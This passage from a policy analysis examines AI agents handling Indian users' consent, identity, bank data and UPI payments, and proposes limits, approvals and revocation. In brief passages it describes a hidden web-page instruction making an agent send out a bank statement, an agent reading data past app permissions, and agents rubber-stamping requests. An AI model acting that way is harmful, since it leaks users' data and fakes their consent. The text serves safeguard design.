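UIDAI suspended both companies' access to e-KYC on 15 December 2017 and fined each 12.7 million rupees. Six days later it let Airtel resume checks for SIM cards only (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *Siphoning off Subsidy Funds of Subscribers*, 2018). UIDAI also ordered an audit by PricewaterhouseCoopers (Firstpost, *Bharti Airtel tells NPCI will return Rs 190 cr LPG subsidy*). The RBI inspected the bank and fined it 50 million rupees in March 2018 (*Reserve Bank of India imposes monetary penalty on Airtel Payments Bank Limited*). The three fines totalled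 about 4% of the redirected money.

In February 2018 the RBI also stopped payments banks from relying on identity checks by phone companies, according to the Ministry of Finance's *New Verification Rule for Payment Banks* (2018). UIDAI told NPCI to block replacements immediately, until NPCI could require the new bank to name the old one and confirm the customer's consent. Banks had to notify the customer by text message and e-mail within 24 hours and give her a way to reverse the change. A customer with neither a phone nor an e-mail address had to sign a paper form before the change.

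An agent might have followed the link in Airtel's terms, or noticed the text message and reversed the change the same day. But if it handled Alice's messages and filed that one as routine, she would never see it and the safeguard would fail. She should hear directly about any approval that changes a default, since its effects continue until someone notices.

### Do people read what they approve?

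Consent fatigue is the loss of attention that occurs when people face more requests than they can reasonably consider. The best-known experiments on skipped terms come from outside India. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for an invented social network. About 74% chose a quick option that skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service included a clause requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment and another about sharing data with their employers, and 98% of participants missed both.

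The students had little at stake, so a borrower may read more carefully. The experiment measured a single sign-up, so it shows that people skip long terms but not that repeated requests wear them down. The aggregator's short, structured requests should be easier to read than a privacy policy. Still, a design that depends on Alice studying every screen looks unrealistic. Even reading everything may not be enough, since the Airtel customers could have read the whole form without learning about the bank account.

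### A careful reader or an automatic yes

An agent can help Alice with consent by reading a half-hour policy in seconds, every time, and explaining it in her own language. It could point out that a loan app has asked for her contacts, or remind her that a lender she repaid last year can still fetch her statements. According to Policy Circle's *Digital public infrastructure*, Indians have no single place to track and revoke permissions across health, welfare and payment systems. An agent could keep a list of these permissions for her, although it would include only the ones the agent knew about.

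One argument against letting agents give consent is that refusing can interfere with the task the user has set. If Alice wants a loan, refusing a request for data may delay it or end the application. If developers judge an agent by how often it completes its task, they will tend to produce one that agrees to requests. Companies could also learn which wording gets a popular agent to agree, as dishonest sellers can with product descriptions, and then use it on millions of people. Agents would then approve nearly every request, even though they read them all.

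Sajjanhar adds an objection about responsibility. When an AI system only assists, a person authorizes the final action and it is clear who is accountable. Once the system acts as a proxy, its guesses become part of the decision, and Sajjanhar asks how people will find and contest its errors when it constantly acts for them.

Both outcomes are possible, and the agent's power to refuse requests probably matters more than its ability to read them. An agent that summarises every request and then approves it is worse than no agent, because it produces a record of careful consent that nobody gave. If the agent instead rejected unnecessary requests itself and brought the rest to Alice, she would see fewer screens and still decide what to approve. A developer could test this by sending an agent requests like the telemedicine app's and counting how many it refuses.

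Some requests would never reach the agent. The Act lets the government use data from an earlier benefit application, or from certain official databases, to provide another benefit without asking for consent again. An agent that refuses more often would therefore not protect someone whose welfare record is wrong.

### Identity papers, bank data and payments in one place

In India, Alice's documents, bank data and payment authority are in separate systems. An agent may need all three to apply for a loan, which can require an identity document, six months of transactions and a fee. In *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a civil society expert calls the access to personal data that agents need "unprecedented". Mohanty warns that the risk of fraud may increase when agents both collect health and financial information and make payments.

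The combination is more dangerous than its parts. The table is inferred from how the systems work, not from reported attacks on agents.

| What a thief controls | What the thief could do |
|---|---|
| Identity documents | Start applications in Alice's name, but fail when a code goes to her phone |
| Bank data | Learn her salary, her balance and whom she pays, and make a convincing scam call |
| Payment authority | Spend up to the limits she set |
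| All three, plus her messages | Apply for a loan in her name, supply the statements and codes, and time payments to look normal |

Spending limits do little about the problem in the last row. UPI Circle would cap what the agent pays at 15,000 rupees a month, but it would not stop someone from borrowing ten times as much in Alice's name. In the Delhi loan fraud, someone first had to change the phone number linked to the victim's Aadhaar to receive the codes. An agent with access to messages may be able to get the codes without changing the number.

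A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose three separate services hold Alice's documents, bank data and payment authority, and each has an independent 1% chance of a break-in during a year. The chance that thieves get into all three is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

If Alice uses three separate services, each with an independent 1% chance of a break-in, the chance that at least one is breached is about 3%, and the chance that all three are breached is one in a million. If one agent holds everything and has the same 1% chance, she would suffer fewer small breaches, but the chance of everything being exposed would be one in a hundred. The true gap is smaller because real services are less independent than this. For example, a thief with her unlocked phone might open all three.

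If an agent uses the same memory for banking and shopping, a hidden instruction on a web page could make it send out a user's bank statement while buying a rice cooker. Mohanty also notes that an agent may override the permissions a user has set for individual apps. Alice might refuse to let a shopping app see her bank balance, but the agent could still read it from the screen and pass it on.

The developer can keep some of the old separation by giving the agent only the data it needs for each task. The agent could prove Alice's age with the Aadhaar Verifiable Credential. For the loan, the agent could have the bank send her statements to the lender through the aggregator, without opening them itself. The agent would then be less able to warn her that the lender is asking for too much history, but it could still read the lender's request.

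## How one error spreads through linked systems

If Alice applies for a loan through her agent, she depends on UIDAI, an Account Aggregator, HDFC, the lender and NPCI. A fault at any one of them could delay her loan and affect millions of other people. Faults can spread in three ways. Software may overload a shared system with requests. One office may pass wrong data to others, which then act on it. Many agents may make the same mistake at once because they run on the same AI model. Overload and wrong data have already harmed people in India without any AI agents involved. The risk from shared models is inferred.

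### The UPI outage of 12 April 2025

A large share of UPI payments failed for five hours on 12 April 2025. Banks' ordinary software, not AI agents, caused the outage by checking the status of payments with NPCI so often that it overloaded the network.

A single payment takes about 10 digital "hops" between banks and NPCI, according to Business Standard's *UPI outages* (2025). A delay at any hop can leave the payer and the shop unsure whether the money has moved, so a bank that gets no confirmation can send NPCI a "check transaction" request.

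The timeline combines user complaints from Outlook Business' *From GPay to Paytm* with NPCI's account from Outlook Money's *UPI Outage Attributed To Surge In API Calls From Banks, Says NPCI*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:26 am | Users start reporting failed payments to DownDetector, a website that tracks outages |
| 11:40 am | Complaints peak at more than 2,200, and the success rate falls to about 50% for nearly two hours |
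| Early afternoon | The success rate rises to about 80% and stays there for some three hours |
| 4:15 pm | NPCI puts a temporary fix in place |
| 4:40 pm | The success rate is back to normal |

If people tried to pay at a steady rate all afternoon, the average success rate was (2 × 50% + 3 × 80%) ÷ 5, or 68%, and nearly a third of payments failed.

NPCI told banks that some of them had sent repeated requests without waiting for replies, and had also asked about old transactions (Gupta, 2025, *UPI outage caused due to certain banks, says NPCI*). NPCI first followed its standard procedure and took certain sites out of operation, which helped only a little. UPI runs at three sites at once so that the others can carry on if one breaks down, but closing a site does not reduce the number of incoming requests. NPCI also told the banks responsible to stop sending these requests. The temporary fix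 came four hours and 35 minutes after the success rate fell.

Earlier disruptions had been shorter. *UPI outages in early 2025 indicate need for tighter controls and monitoring*, a summary by the consultancy Kapronasia, lists 187 minutes for a disruption in January 2022 and 95 minutes for those in March 2025.

The cause of the flood of checks is less clear. Banks normally send them when the receiving bank has not answered, so a smaller delay may have come first. Business Standard's sources thought that one server going down could start such a cascade. One participant in the UPI system told the newspaper that nobody enforced the existing limits on status checks, because the network worked with "trusted partners".

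### How retries make a slowdown worse

Suppose a payment system can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800 payments a second. One large bank then stops answering for a minute, which leaves 400 payments a second without a reply. The other banks' software checks the status of each unanswered payment every 10 seconds.

By the end of the minute, the software is checking on payments made 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds earlier, 400 from each point. That adds 2,000 checks a second to the 800 new payments, for a total of nearly three times what the system can handle. The overload also delays payments that had nothing to do with the slow bank, so the software starts checking on those as well. The checks may keep the system overloaded even after the slow bank recovers.

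Now suppose the software must wait 90 seconds before its first check and may check each payment only three times. It would send no checks during the minute of trouble, and most of the 24,000 delayed payments may have gone through before it could ask. Even if none had, the checks would add at most 400 requests a second, for a total of 1,200. The system would still be overloaded, but far less so. Checks on the payments delayed in that minute could not exceed 72,000, or three for each payment. A longer breakdown would delay more payments and so raise this limit.

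Software can reduce the load further by waiting longer after each failed attempt and adding a random delay, so that thousands of programs don't all retry in the same second. But a customer may then stand at a shop counter for a minute and a half without knowing whether she has paid.

A cap on checks also doesn't stop software from sending the payment again. An agent that can't find out whether Alice has paid for her groceries might place a second order. The network would then have more work, and Alice might pay twice.

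### NPCI's limits, and agents that have to live with them

On 26 April 2025, two weeks after the outage, NPCI set its first new limits, which cover status checks, according to Free Press Journal's *UPI Status Check Rules Tightened, NPCI Moves To Prevent Repeat Outages*. Onmanorama's *New UPI rules effective from August 1* (2025) lists the other limits in the table, which took effect that August.

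| Request | Limit |
|---|---|
| Status of a payment | First check after 90 seconds, and no more than three checks, preferably within two hours |
| Account balance | 50 a day in each app, and only when the user asks |
| List of linked bank accounts | 25 a day |
| Scheduled automatic payments | Only before 10 am, from 1 to 5 pm, or after 9:30 pm |

The 90-second wait was to fall to 45 to 60 seconds once banks had changed their timers. A bank that still has no answer must check NPCI's settlement files, which record the final result, or query a separate dispute system once. The Hans India's *NPCI directs banks to limit ‘check transaction’ API usage* adds that banks may no longer send a whole file of old queries as a burst of live requests.

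A further circular in May 2025 covered ten types of request. Banks that broke the rules could face penalties or a ban on signing up new customers, according to Kawale's *NPCI steps up UPI vigil to prevent future disruptions in core network*. Banks also had to queue automated requests and, during the busiest hours, hold back any request that no customer had started, according to BOOM's *NPCI Rolls Out New Limits On UPI Balance Checks, Among Other Guidelines*.

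These rules address the right problem, but at first they relied on banks to limit their own software, which banks had failed to do in April. That spring, NPCI was still only considering automatic limits on its own side. In June it again reminded members to use these requests properly, according to its *Abridged Minutes of UPI and Services Steering Committee Meeting* (2025).

NPCI wrote the limits for apps and banks, and an agent could reach them quickly. If Alice's agent operated the payment app on her phone and checked her balance every five minutes, it would use up the day's 50 checks in just over four hours. Alice could not then check her balance in that app until the earliest checks were more than 24 hours old. The rule also bars apps from checking balances automatically, but it is unclear whether a check by an agent counts as the user's own. The agent could avoid the problem by reading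 the balance that banks must now display after every successful payment.

Agents that respond to events could cause a different kind of overload. Pine Labs' P3P already lets people have an agent buy gold when the price reaches a target. If a million agents had the same target and all paid within 10 seconds, UPI would receive 100,000 payments a second, about ten times its average. NPCI can move electricity bill payments to a quiet hour, but it can't control when the gold price falls. Spreading the million payments at random over an hour would reduce the rate to about 280 a second, but many customers would miss the price they wanted.

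### False matches in Telangana

A wrong record can go unnoticed for months, unlike an overload, which makes payments fail immediately. Every office that receives the record may treat it as correct.

The southern state of Telangana checks who qualifies for welfare with Samagra Vedika, a system that combines as many as 30 government databases. The state built it in 2016 to help police in Hyderabad profile suspects. It then used the system to look for people who received subsidised food but were too well off to qualify. A family that owns a car, for example, cannot have a food security card.

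The databases have no single number that identifies the same person in all of them, and clerks spell names differently. Amnesty International (2024) gives the example of "N Radha Murali Krishna", who might appear elsewhere as "N Radha Muralee Krishna". Samagra Vedika therefore uses entity resolution, a method of estimating which records belong to the same person. Such software usually works in three stages:

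1. It cleans up the records and discards pairs that clearly don't match.
2. It compares the names, addresses and birth dates in the remaining pairs and scores how likely each pair is to be one person.
3. It groups the records that it has judged to be the same person into a single profile.

If officials require a high score for a match, the software will miss some car owners whose names have two spellings, but if they accept a low one, it will assign cars to people who don't own one. David Nolan of Amnesty International said that governments have a reason to prefer false matches, because they must find enough fraud to justify the cost of the system.

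Even very rare matching errors add up because there are so many possible pairs of records. Comparing 10 million people with 5 million car registrations, for instance, involves 50 trillion pairs. If the software wrongly matched one pair in a billion, it would still link 50,000 cars to the wrong people.

Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, lost her food rations because of an error of this kind. Software confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), which republished an Al Jazeera investigation. Officials had cancelled the family's ration card in 2016, and in 2021 they rejected her application to renew it because of the car. With a charity's help, she traced the registration number to the car's real owner. Officials then accepted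 that the software was wrong but refused her again, saying her family earned too much, which Al Jazeera found was untrue. She was still waiting for a card in January 2024.

Officials could overrule the software, but they had to give reasons and evidence, whereas agreeing took no extra work. People in that position may check very little, even if the final decision is officially theirs.

In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck 1.9 million cards deleted since 2016. People submitted 491,899 applications. By July the state had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. This 7.5% can't be read as the software's error rate, because it leaves out everyone who did not apply and some of those approved may have lost their cards for other reasons. The government had said that the system assigned a house or vehicle to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases, but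 that is a rate of wrong matches and can't be compared with the share of applications approved. Amnesty International tried to test the software independently but could not get access to it.

### Corrections that did not spread in Haryana

The northern state of Haryana has a family database called Parivar Pehchan Patra, which every household needs in order to claim welfare. It draws on records of births, deaths, tax, property, jobs and electricity use. A state official described it to Al Jazeera as the "single source of truth".

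In March 2022 Ram Chander and his wife Ompati, both 60, found that the family database listed them as dead and that their pensions had stopped. They submitted a sworn statement that they were alive. In July officials corrected the family database, but another government database still listed them as dead. Ram Chander went back and forth between the district office, which told him it had fixed the mistake, and a local data clerk, who could see that it had not. The pensions resumed about six months after they stopped, according to Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024).

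Another pensioner, Daya Kor, lost her money because the database listed her income as 600,000 rupees a year, and listed the same income for her nine-year-old granddaughter. Officials told her son that he needed an income certificate to correct the entry, but he needed the family's entry in the database to get the certificate.

The state's own figures show that these were not isolated cases.

| Benefit | Stopped | Later restored or found eligible |
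|---|---|---|
| Old-age pensions, as the chief minister reported in August 2023 | 63,353 | 44,050 (70%) |
| All types of pension, up to 18 February 2023 | 104,655 | 67,614 (65%) |
| Ration cards for poor families, December 2022 | 960,235 families | 130,068 families (14%) |

The figures for all pensions are from the Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023). In the later of the survey's two periods, officials withheld 35,535 pensions in Yamunanagar district and restored 32,741 of them. No other district had more than 2,144 withheld in that period. One bulk mistake would explain this, although the government gave no reason. Without Yamunanagar, the share restored over both periods falls from 65% to 50%, which is still very high for a system meant to identify people who don't qualify.

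The ration card figures come from a second Haryana Assembly answer with the same title. The state restored those cards only to families who asked for another check, so the 14% could mean that most cancellations were correct or that many families never asked. According to the answer, when the state had no official record of income, five local people, including a student and a social worker, each estimated it separately, and "logic-based artificial intelligence" produced the final figure.

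It is not clear how many of Haryana's errors came from the software. The chief minister said the pension decisions relied on information families had supplied, and the state did not tell Al Jazeera whether clerks or the software had made the mistakes. Either way, a wrong entry in one database stopped a pension that another office paid.

An agent could have helped Ram Chander by checking both databases and sending the same proof to each. But an agent working for the pension department could easily have made things worse. If it assumed the family database was correct, it would have rejected his sworn statement because the database listed him as dead.

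### Mohanty's scenario of three banking agents

In Haryana, one office trusted another's records. Mohanty applies the same idea to AI agents in a scenario, not a real event. A bank uses one agent to verify new customers, another to approve loans and a third to pay out money. It unfolds as follows:

1. A foreign attacker finds a weakness in the verification agent's procedure and opens accounts for people who do not exist.
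2. The lending agent sees that the verification agent has approved these customers, and gives them credit.
3. The payment agent sees approved loans and sends the money.
4. The attacker moves the money across borders and copies genuine customers' identity data to servers abroad before anyone at the bank notices.

Mohanty uses the scenario to argue that harm can spread from individuals to a company, a country and eventually relations between states. The spread within the bank is plausible because each agent does its normal job with false information. The wider effects depend on much more, such as how much money the attacker takes and whether a foreign government is involved.

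The bank in the scenario appears to have three safeguards, but really has one. Suppose each agent can catch 90% of false identities. If all three examined the evidence independently, the share that got past them would be:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000

If the lending and payment agents accepted the first agent's approval without checking the identity themselves, the bank would pay about 100 out of 1,000 fake applicants instead of one.

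Checking everything three times would be slow and would turn away more real customers, including those whom biometric checks already exclude. The lending agent could instead look only for warning signs that the verification agent would not see. Fifty new customers who all ask for the maximum loan on their first day would be suspicious even if each one's documents looked perfect.

### How small errors add up

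A long task gives an agent more chances to fail. Let p be the chance of an error at each step and n the number of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The expression in brackets is the chance of getting one step right. Raising it to the power n gives the chance of getting all n steps right, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one error. With an error rate of 0.5% per step and 10 steps, this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%.

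| Steps | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 22.2% |
| 100 | 39.4% |

An industry leader whom Mohanty interviewed suggested simply multiplying the chance of error at each step by the number of steps. For 10 steps this gives 5%, which is very close to the formula's result. For 300 steps it gives 150%, which is impossible as a probability, while the formula gives 78%. The simple rule is still useful for finding the average number of errors, which is 1.5 for a 300-step task.

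The formula no longer works when one error makes others more likely. If Alice's agent misreads a pack size, it may then get the quantity, the price comparison and the budget wrong as well. In the extreme case, all 10 steps depend on the same fact. The chance of any error is then only 0.5%, but an error makes every step wrong. The formula also overstates the danger if a later step catches an earlier mistake, such as when an agent notices that the total is too high and rechecks the basket.

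### Agents that share a model

Separate agents can fail together for a similar reason. If two customers use the same product, their agents run on the same AI model with much the same instructions from the developer. The model's output varies somewhat at random, but a product page that confuses one agent will probably confuse many of the others, and an update can give all of them a new fault on the same day.

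Suppose 100,000 agents each make one payment a day, and each has a 0.1% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, about 100 payments will be wrong each day, and the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If instead every agent has the same faults at the same time, all 100,000 payments will be wrong on about one day in 1,000, and none will be wrong on the other days. The average is still 100 a day, but a bank with only enough staff to deal with 100 complaints a day could not deal with 100,000 at once.

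Real agents should fall somewhere between these extremes. In Louck and colleagues' tests of manipulation by sellers, a false claim about stock rarely fooled Claude Opus 5 and often, but not always, fooled Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These laboratory tests involved a deliberate attack, so they don't show how often agents in everyday use make the same honest mistake.

Using several models limits the size of the worst failure. If the 100,000 agents were divided equally among five models with unrelated faults, a fault in one model would affect at most 20,000 agents, though failures would occur about five times as often. But the models may share faults. In another of Louck and colleagues' tests, models from six organisations accepted a false reason for choosing a product more than half the time on average, so changing supplier does not guarantee a different result.

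A shared model also weakens checks by other agents. If a bank's checking agent and Alice's shopping agent run on the same model, the bank's agent may misread the pack size in the same way and approve the order.

### An estimate for UPI

The effect on a national system depends on how many payments agents make. The following estimate is hypothetical, since neither the agents' share of payments nor their error rate is known. Suppose UPI carries 790 million payments a day, agents make 1% of them, and 0.1% of the agents' payments are wrong:

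790,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 7,900 wrong payments a day

At the November 2026 average of 824 million payments a day, the answer would be 8,240.

If each of the 7,900 payments were for 500 rupees, they would total about 4 million rupees (roughly $41,000) a day, a tiny fraction of the trillion rupees that UPI moves daily. But there would be nearly 2.9 million wrong payments a year, and someone would have to notice each one and ask for the money back.

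The 0.1% error rate may well be too low. The best models in Chen and colleagues' tests failed one task in 80 when they handled money, and agents did far worse at choosing products in Visa's shopping test. An error rate of 1% would bring the daily total to 79,000.

The total would also vary more from day to day if many agents shared a model. Suppose one agent makes a tenth of all agent payments, or 790,000 a day, and a faulty update causes it to get one in ten wrong. That agent alone would make 79,000 wrong payments a day, ten times the usual number for all agents. If the update also caused it to resend payments that seemed slow, it could overload UPI the same day.

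## Authorization design with limits, approvals and ways to stop

A faulty or manipulated agent can do only as much damage as its authority allows. One expert Mohanty interviewed gave the example of telling an agent "I want to throw a party". The agent might work out the reason for the party, decide whom to invite, send the invitations and buy the supplies. The instruction doesn't specify a budget, a shop or an end date, so someone has to set those limits separately.

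### A credential for the agent

An agent with its own credential doesn't need its owner's PIN. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes a way to provide one by extending OAuth, a standard that lets people connect an app to an account without giving the app their password, and OpenID Connect, which websites use for "sign in with" buttons. The design links three signed records. One identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and a delegation record states what the person has allowed the agent to do. A register of approved agents, like Visa's, covers only the agent's identity.

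Alice's credential for groceries might look like this. The last column shows which UPI feature already has something similar.

| Field | Alice's choice | Nearest UPI feature |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Alice, as an HDFC customer | UPI Circle and Reserve Pay |
| Agent | Her shopping agent, identified by its public key | UPI Circle |
| Permitted actions | Order and pay, but not borrow or change settings | UPI Circle, which limits software to paying merchants |
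| Payees | One online grocer | Reserve Pay |
| Amounts | 1,000 rupees an order and 2,000 a week | Both have limits, but not weekly ones |
| Expiry | Four weeks | Both |

NPCI could get close to this by letting a UPI Circle delegate spend from a Reserve Pay block. The bank would then know which agent was paying, and the money could go to only one shop. NPCI already restricts Reserve Pay to certain types of business. Pine Labs lists nine, including groceries, fast food and taxis.

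The OpenID Foundation, the standards body responsible for OpenID Connect, also recommends in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that agents act openly on a user's behalf rather than posing as the user. An agent that passes work to another agent should pass on only the permissions needed for that work. For example, if Alice's agent uses a second agent to compare prices, the second agent needs permission to search shops but not to pay.

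South and colleagues suggest that people could state permissions in ordinary language and let software turn them into precise rules. This would be convenient, but the software could misinterpret Alice's instructions, just as a shopping agent could. Ordinary code should therefore show her the resulting limits before she approves them.

### Why the bank has to check as well

An agent should check Alice's limits before it orders, so it can look for a cheaper basket instead of having a payment refused. But this check is unreliable when the agent itself is at fault, and a thief with a stolen credential could bypass it by not using the agent's software.

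Aviv and colleagues therefore include independent checks among their security requirements for AP2. Each company that receives a mandate must verify the signatures and limits relevant to its role, even if another company says it has already checked them.

No single company can check everything, since Alice's bank doesn't see the basket and the grocer doesn't see what her agent spent elsewhere. So the bank should enforce the amounts, payees and dates, and the grocer should enforce any limits on goods. If a payment has to pass every check, the strictest limit applies and more payments are refused. Alice's credential allows 1,000 rupees an order, so an order for 1,010 would fail even if she would have paid the extra ten.

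### Two agents sharing 2,000 rupees

A limit on total spending can fail even when every agent checks it. Suppose Alice has one agent for groceries and another for household supplies, and allows them 2,000 rupees a week between them. Both want to place an order for 1,500 rupees at the same moment:

1. The grocery agent reads the remaining budget, which is 2,000 rupees.
2. The household agent reads it before the other has paid, and also sees 2,000.
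3. Each agent concludes that it can afford its order.
4. Each pays 1,500 rupees, for a total of 3,000.

Alice is now 1,000 rupees over her limit, although both agents read the budget correctly. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which action happens first. Ten agents that read the budget at the same time could spend up to 20,000 rupees.

The bank can prevent this by checking the budget and reserving the money in one indivisible step. Let L be the limit, S the amount already spent, R the amount reserved for unfinished payments, and x the new request. The rule is:

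if S + R + x ≤ L, add x to R; otherwise refuse

The bank must finish this step for one request before starting it for another request on the same budget. If the grocery agent's request arrives a millisecond earlier, the sum is 0 + 0 + 1,500, which is below 2,000, so the bank reserves the money. The sum for the household agent's request is then 0 + 1,500 + 1,500, or 3,000, so the bank refuses it. The household agent can still request up to 500 rupees.

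When the grocery payment succeeds, the bank moves the 1,500 rupees from R to S. If the payment fails, the bank subtracts the amount from R and the money becomes available again. A payment with an unknown result is harder to handle, because if the bank releases the money too early and the payment then goes through, Alice's agents could overspend. According to javajack, merchants can retry a failed Reserve Pay debit up to three times in 24 hours, so a reservation might have to last a full day. Each retry should carry the original order number, or the bank might reserve the money twice.

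A Reserve Pay block already works like this for a single shop. If Alice blocked 2,000 rupees with one grocer and both agents ordered there, her bank could pay for the first 1,500-rupee order and refuse the second because only 500 rupees remained. But each merchant needs its own block. If Alice made two 1,000-rupee blocks for two shops, the total would stay within her limit, but neither agent could place a 1,500-rupee order. A shared budget for several shops needs a record that covers all of them, and Alice's bank is the obvious place to keep it.

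### Which payments should Alice approve?

Alice could approve every payment, only those above a certain amount, or only those that look unusual. Approving everything gives her the most control but also the most work. A threshold is easy to understand and enforce, but it doesn't catch mistaken payments below the limit. A check for unusual payments can catch a small order from an unfamiliar shop, but it relies on software to decide what is unusual.

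India's fraud statistics show why thresholds are attractive. According to RBI's April 2026 discussion paper, *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds*, payments above 10,000 rupees make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money, and payments above 50,000 rupees account for nearly 92% of the money. By questioning only large payments, a bank could leave most customers alone most of the time and still check the payments responsible for nearly all the losses.

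The same thresholds would have almost no effect on agents' payments, because under current limits no payment through UPI Circle or Reserve Pay can exceed 10,000 rupees. Small frauds also affect many people. Indians reported 2.8 million digital payment frauds in 2025, worth 229 billion rupees (about $2.4 billion). If the RBI's proportions applied that year, about 1.5 million of these cases involved 10,000 rupees or less, with an average loss of roughly 2,200 rupees, slightly more than Alice's weekly grocery budget.

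An agent's threshold should therefore be low and apply to the total spent since Alice's last approval. If it applied to each payment separately, an agent with a 1,000-rupee threshold could place three 900-rupee orders without asking. With a running total, it would have to ask before the second order.

The best choice also depends on how carefully Alice reads the requests. Suppose her agents make 1,000 payments, of which 10 are wrong. One in ten payments is above her threshold, and errors are equally likely at any size. Software that looks for unusual payments flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. Alice notices 90% of errors when she gets few requests, but only 30% when she has to approve every payment. All these figures are invented for illustration.

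| | Every payment | Above a threshold | Unusual payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests Alice sees | 1,000 | 100 | About 58 |
| Wrong payments among them | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Errors she notices | 3 | About 1 | About 7 |

In this example, Alice catches more errors by reviewing fewer payments. If she could stay equally alert through all 1,000 requests, requiring her approval for every one would work best, catching nine errors. The threshold catches the fewest errors, only one, but that one is likely to be expensive.

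A combination of approval rules seems best for most people. Alice could approve her agent's first order from a new shop, any order that takes unapproved spending past her threshold, and any payment her bank considers unusual. None of these rules would reliably catch an ordinary order for the wrong rice. A check based on price, like the one in A-VIP, could catch some purchases where a seller has steered the agent towards a more expensive product.

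### Do people notice errors on approval screens?

Experiments with online banking suggest that people often miss changes to payment details. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization in Online Bank Security Systems* (AlZomai et al., 2008), participants made transfers at a simulated bank and had to check the payment details in a text message before confirming. When the researchers changed the destination account number, some participants confirmed the payment anyway. They missed a change to one digit more often than a change to several.

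People can also overlook something that is missing. For *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter and colleagues removed the personal picture that a bank showed customers to prove its login page was genuine. Of the 25 participants using their own accounts, 23 entered their passwords anyway. They were in a laboratory and may have trusted the researchers, so they might have been more careful at home.

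*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones people let through. But people who approve nearly every request have little reason to read the next one closely.

These studies support showing Alice fewer requests and making errors easier to see. A screen that shows only "Pay 9,000 rupees?" requires her to remember what she normally spends. A more useful screen would show the amount beside her 2,000-rupee limit and highlight products she has never bought. It should also separate the seller's explanations from the limits Alice set. In Aviv and colleagues' camera demonstration, the user accepted a higher limit after the approval screen repeated the seller's reason for it.

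### Taking authority back

Alice needs to be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. If she can only tell it to stop, a faulty agent might misinterpret the instruction or have other orders in progress. Her bank should therefore refuse the agent's payments as soon as she cancels its credential.

An expiry date also ends authority, but more slowly. If a shop accepts a credential that lasts an hour and never checks whether Alice has cancelled it, the agent could keep ordering for up to an hour after she cancels. Checking a live record before each payment prevents this, but the record has to be available whenever somebody pays. Live checks should be easier on UPI than elsewhere because Alice's bank must approve every debit and can keep the record itself. Any authority that the agent has passed to other agents should end when its own does.

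Cancelling a Reserve Pay block can be awkward. Pine Labs tells merchants that customers can't cancel a block in their UPI app and must ask the merchant to do it. Otherwise, the bank releases the money when the block expires, up to 90 days later. NPCI's *UPI Reserve Pay Guidelines* require the merchant's app to let customers create, change and cancel blocks from a clearly marked place in their profile. Both can be true if customers cancel through the merchant's app. Alice would then depend on the shop that profits from her agent's orders, and she would have to open six apps to cancel blocks with six shops.

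A pause would often be enough. According to Setu's developer documentation, companies can pause, resume or cancel a live Reserve Pay mandate. If banks offered customers the same choice, Alice could pause one agent while she investigated a strange order. She would also need a telephone or branch option in case she lost her phone.

### The RBI's draft of 23 November 2026

The RBI has proposed several new controls for bank customers, mainly to prevent fraud by people. It is accepting comments on the draft until 14 December 2026, and most of the rules would take effect on 1 July 2027.

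Customers could switch off a payment channel, such as mobile banking, completely or at certain times. They could also set a maximum for each payment, for each recipient, and for the daily total through each channel and through all digital channels together. According to MK, in *RBI draft*, these limits would override any higher limit set by the bank or the payment system. Yadav (2026), in *RBI Eyes ‘Stop Switch’ For Bank Accounts*, gives the example of a customer who sets a limit of 20,000 rupees a day for one recipient. The bank would refuse anything above that, even if its own standard limit were higher.

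These controls would help Alice, but they are not designed for agents. She could limit payments to her grocer to 2,000 rupees a day, but her agent could still spend 14,000 there in a week. The controls also apply to the whole account, so a low daily limit on UPI would restrict Alice's own payments too. Banks may offer more controls than the draft requires, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). A separate limit for each agent would be useful.

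Customers could also name a trusted person to approve large transfers. In April the RBI suggested making this compulsory for people aged 70 or over and people with disabilities, for transfers above 50,000 rupees. The November version is voluntary, and customers choose the amount. IANS's *RBI proposes ‘Stop Switch’ for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026) describes how it would work:

1. The customer starts a transfer above the amount she has chosen.
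2. The bank sends the trusted person the amount, the recipient's details and any note the customer has added.
3. The trusted person has one hour to approve or reject the transfer.
4. If the trusted person rejects it or doesn't reply, the bank cancels it.

The RBI argues that this check would help because the trusted person is unlikely to be under the same pressure as the scam victim. But a legitimate transfer may be delayed or fail because that person is busy. The check would also exclude UPI payments, payments to merchants and recurring payments, so it would miss nearly everything a shopping agent does. Its rule that silence means refusal would still suit agents well. If Alice didn't answer a request about an unusual order, her bank could cancel the order instead of assuming that she agreed.

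### Would the stop switch stop an agent?

The draft also requires banks to provide a "Stop Switch", which customers could use when they suspect fraud. The switch would block new payments by the customer and prevent anyone from creating a payment mandate or registering the account on a new third-party UPI app, but the account could still receive money. Singapore already has something similar, according to Business Today's *What is RBI's kill switch proposal* (2026).

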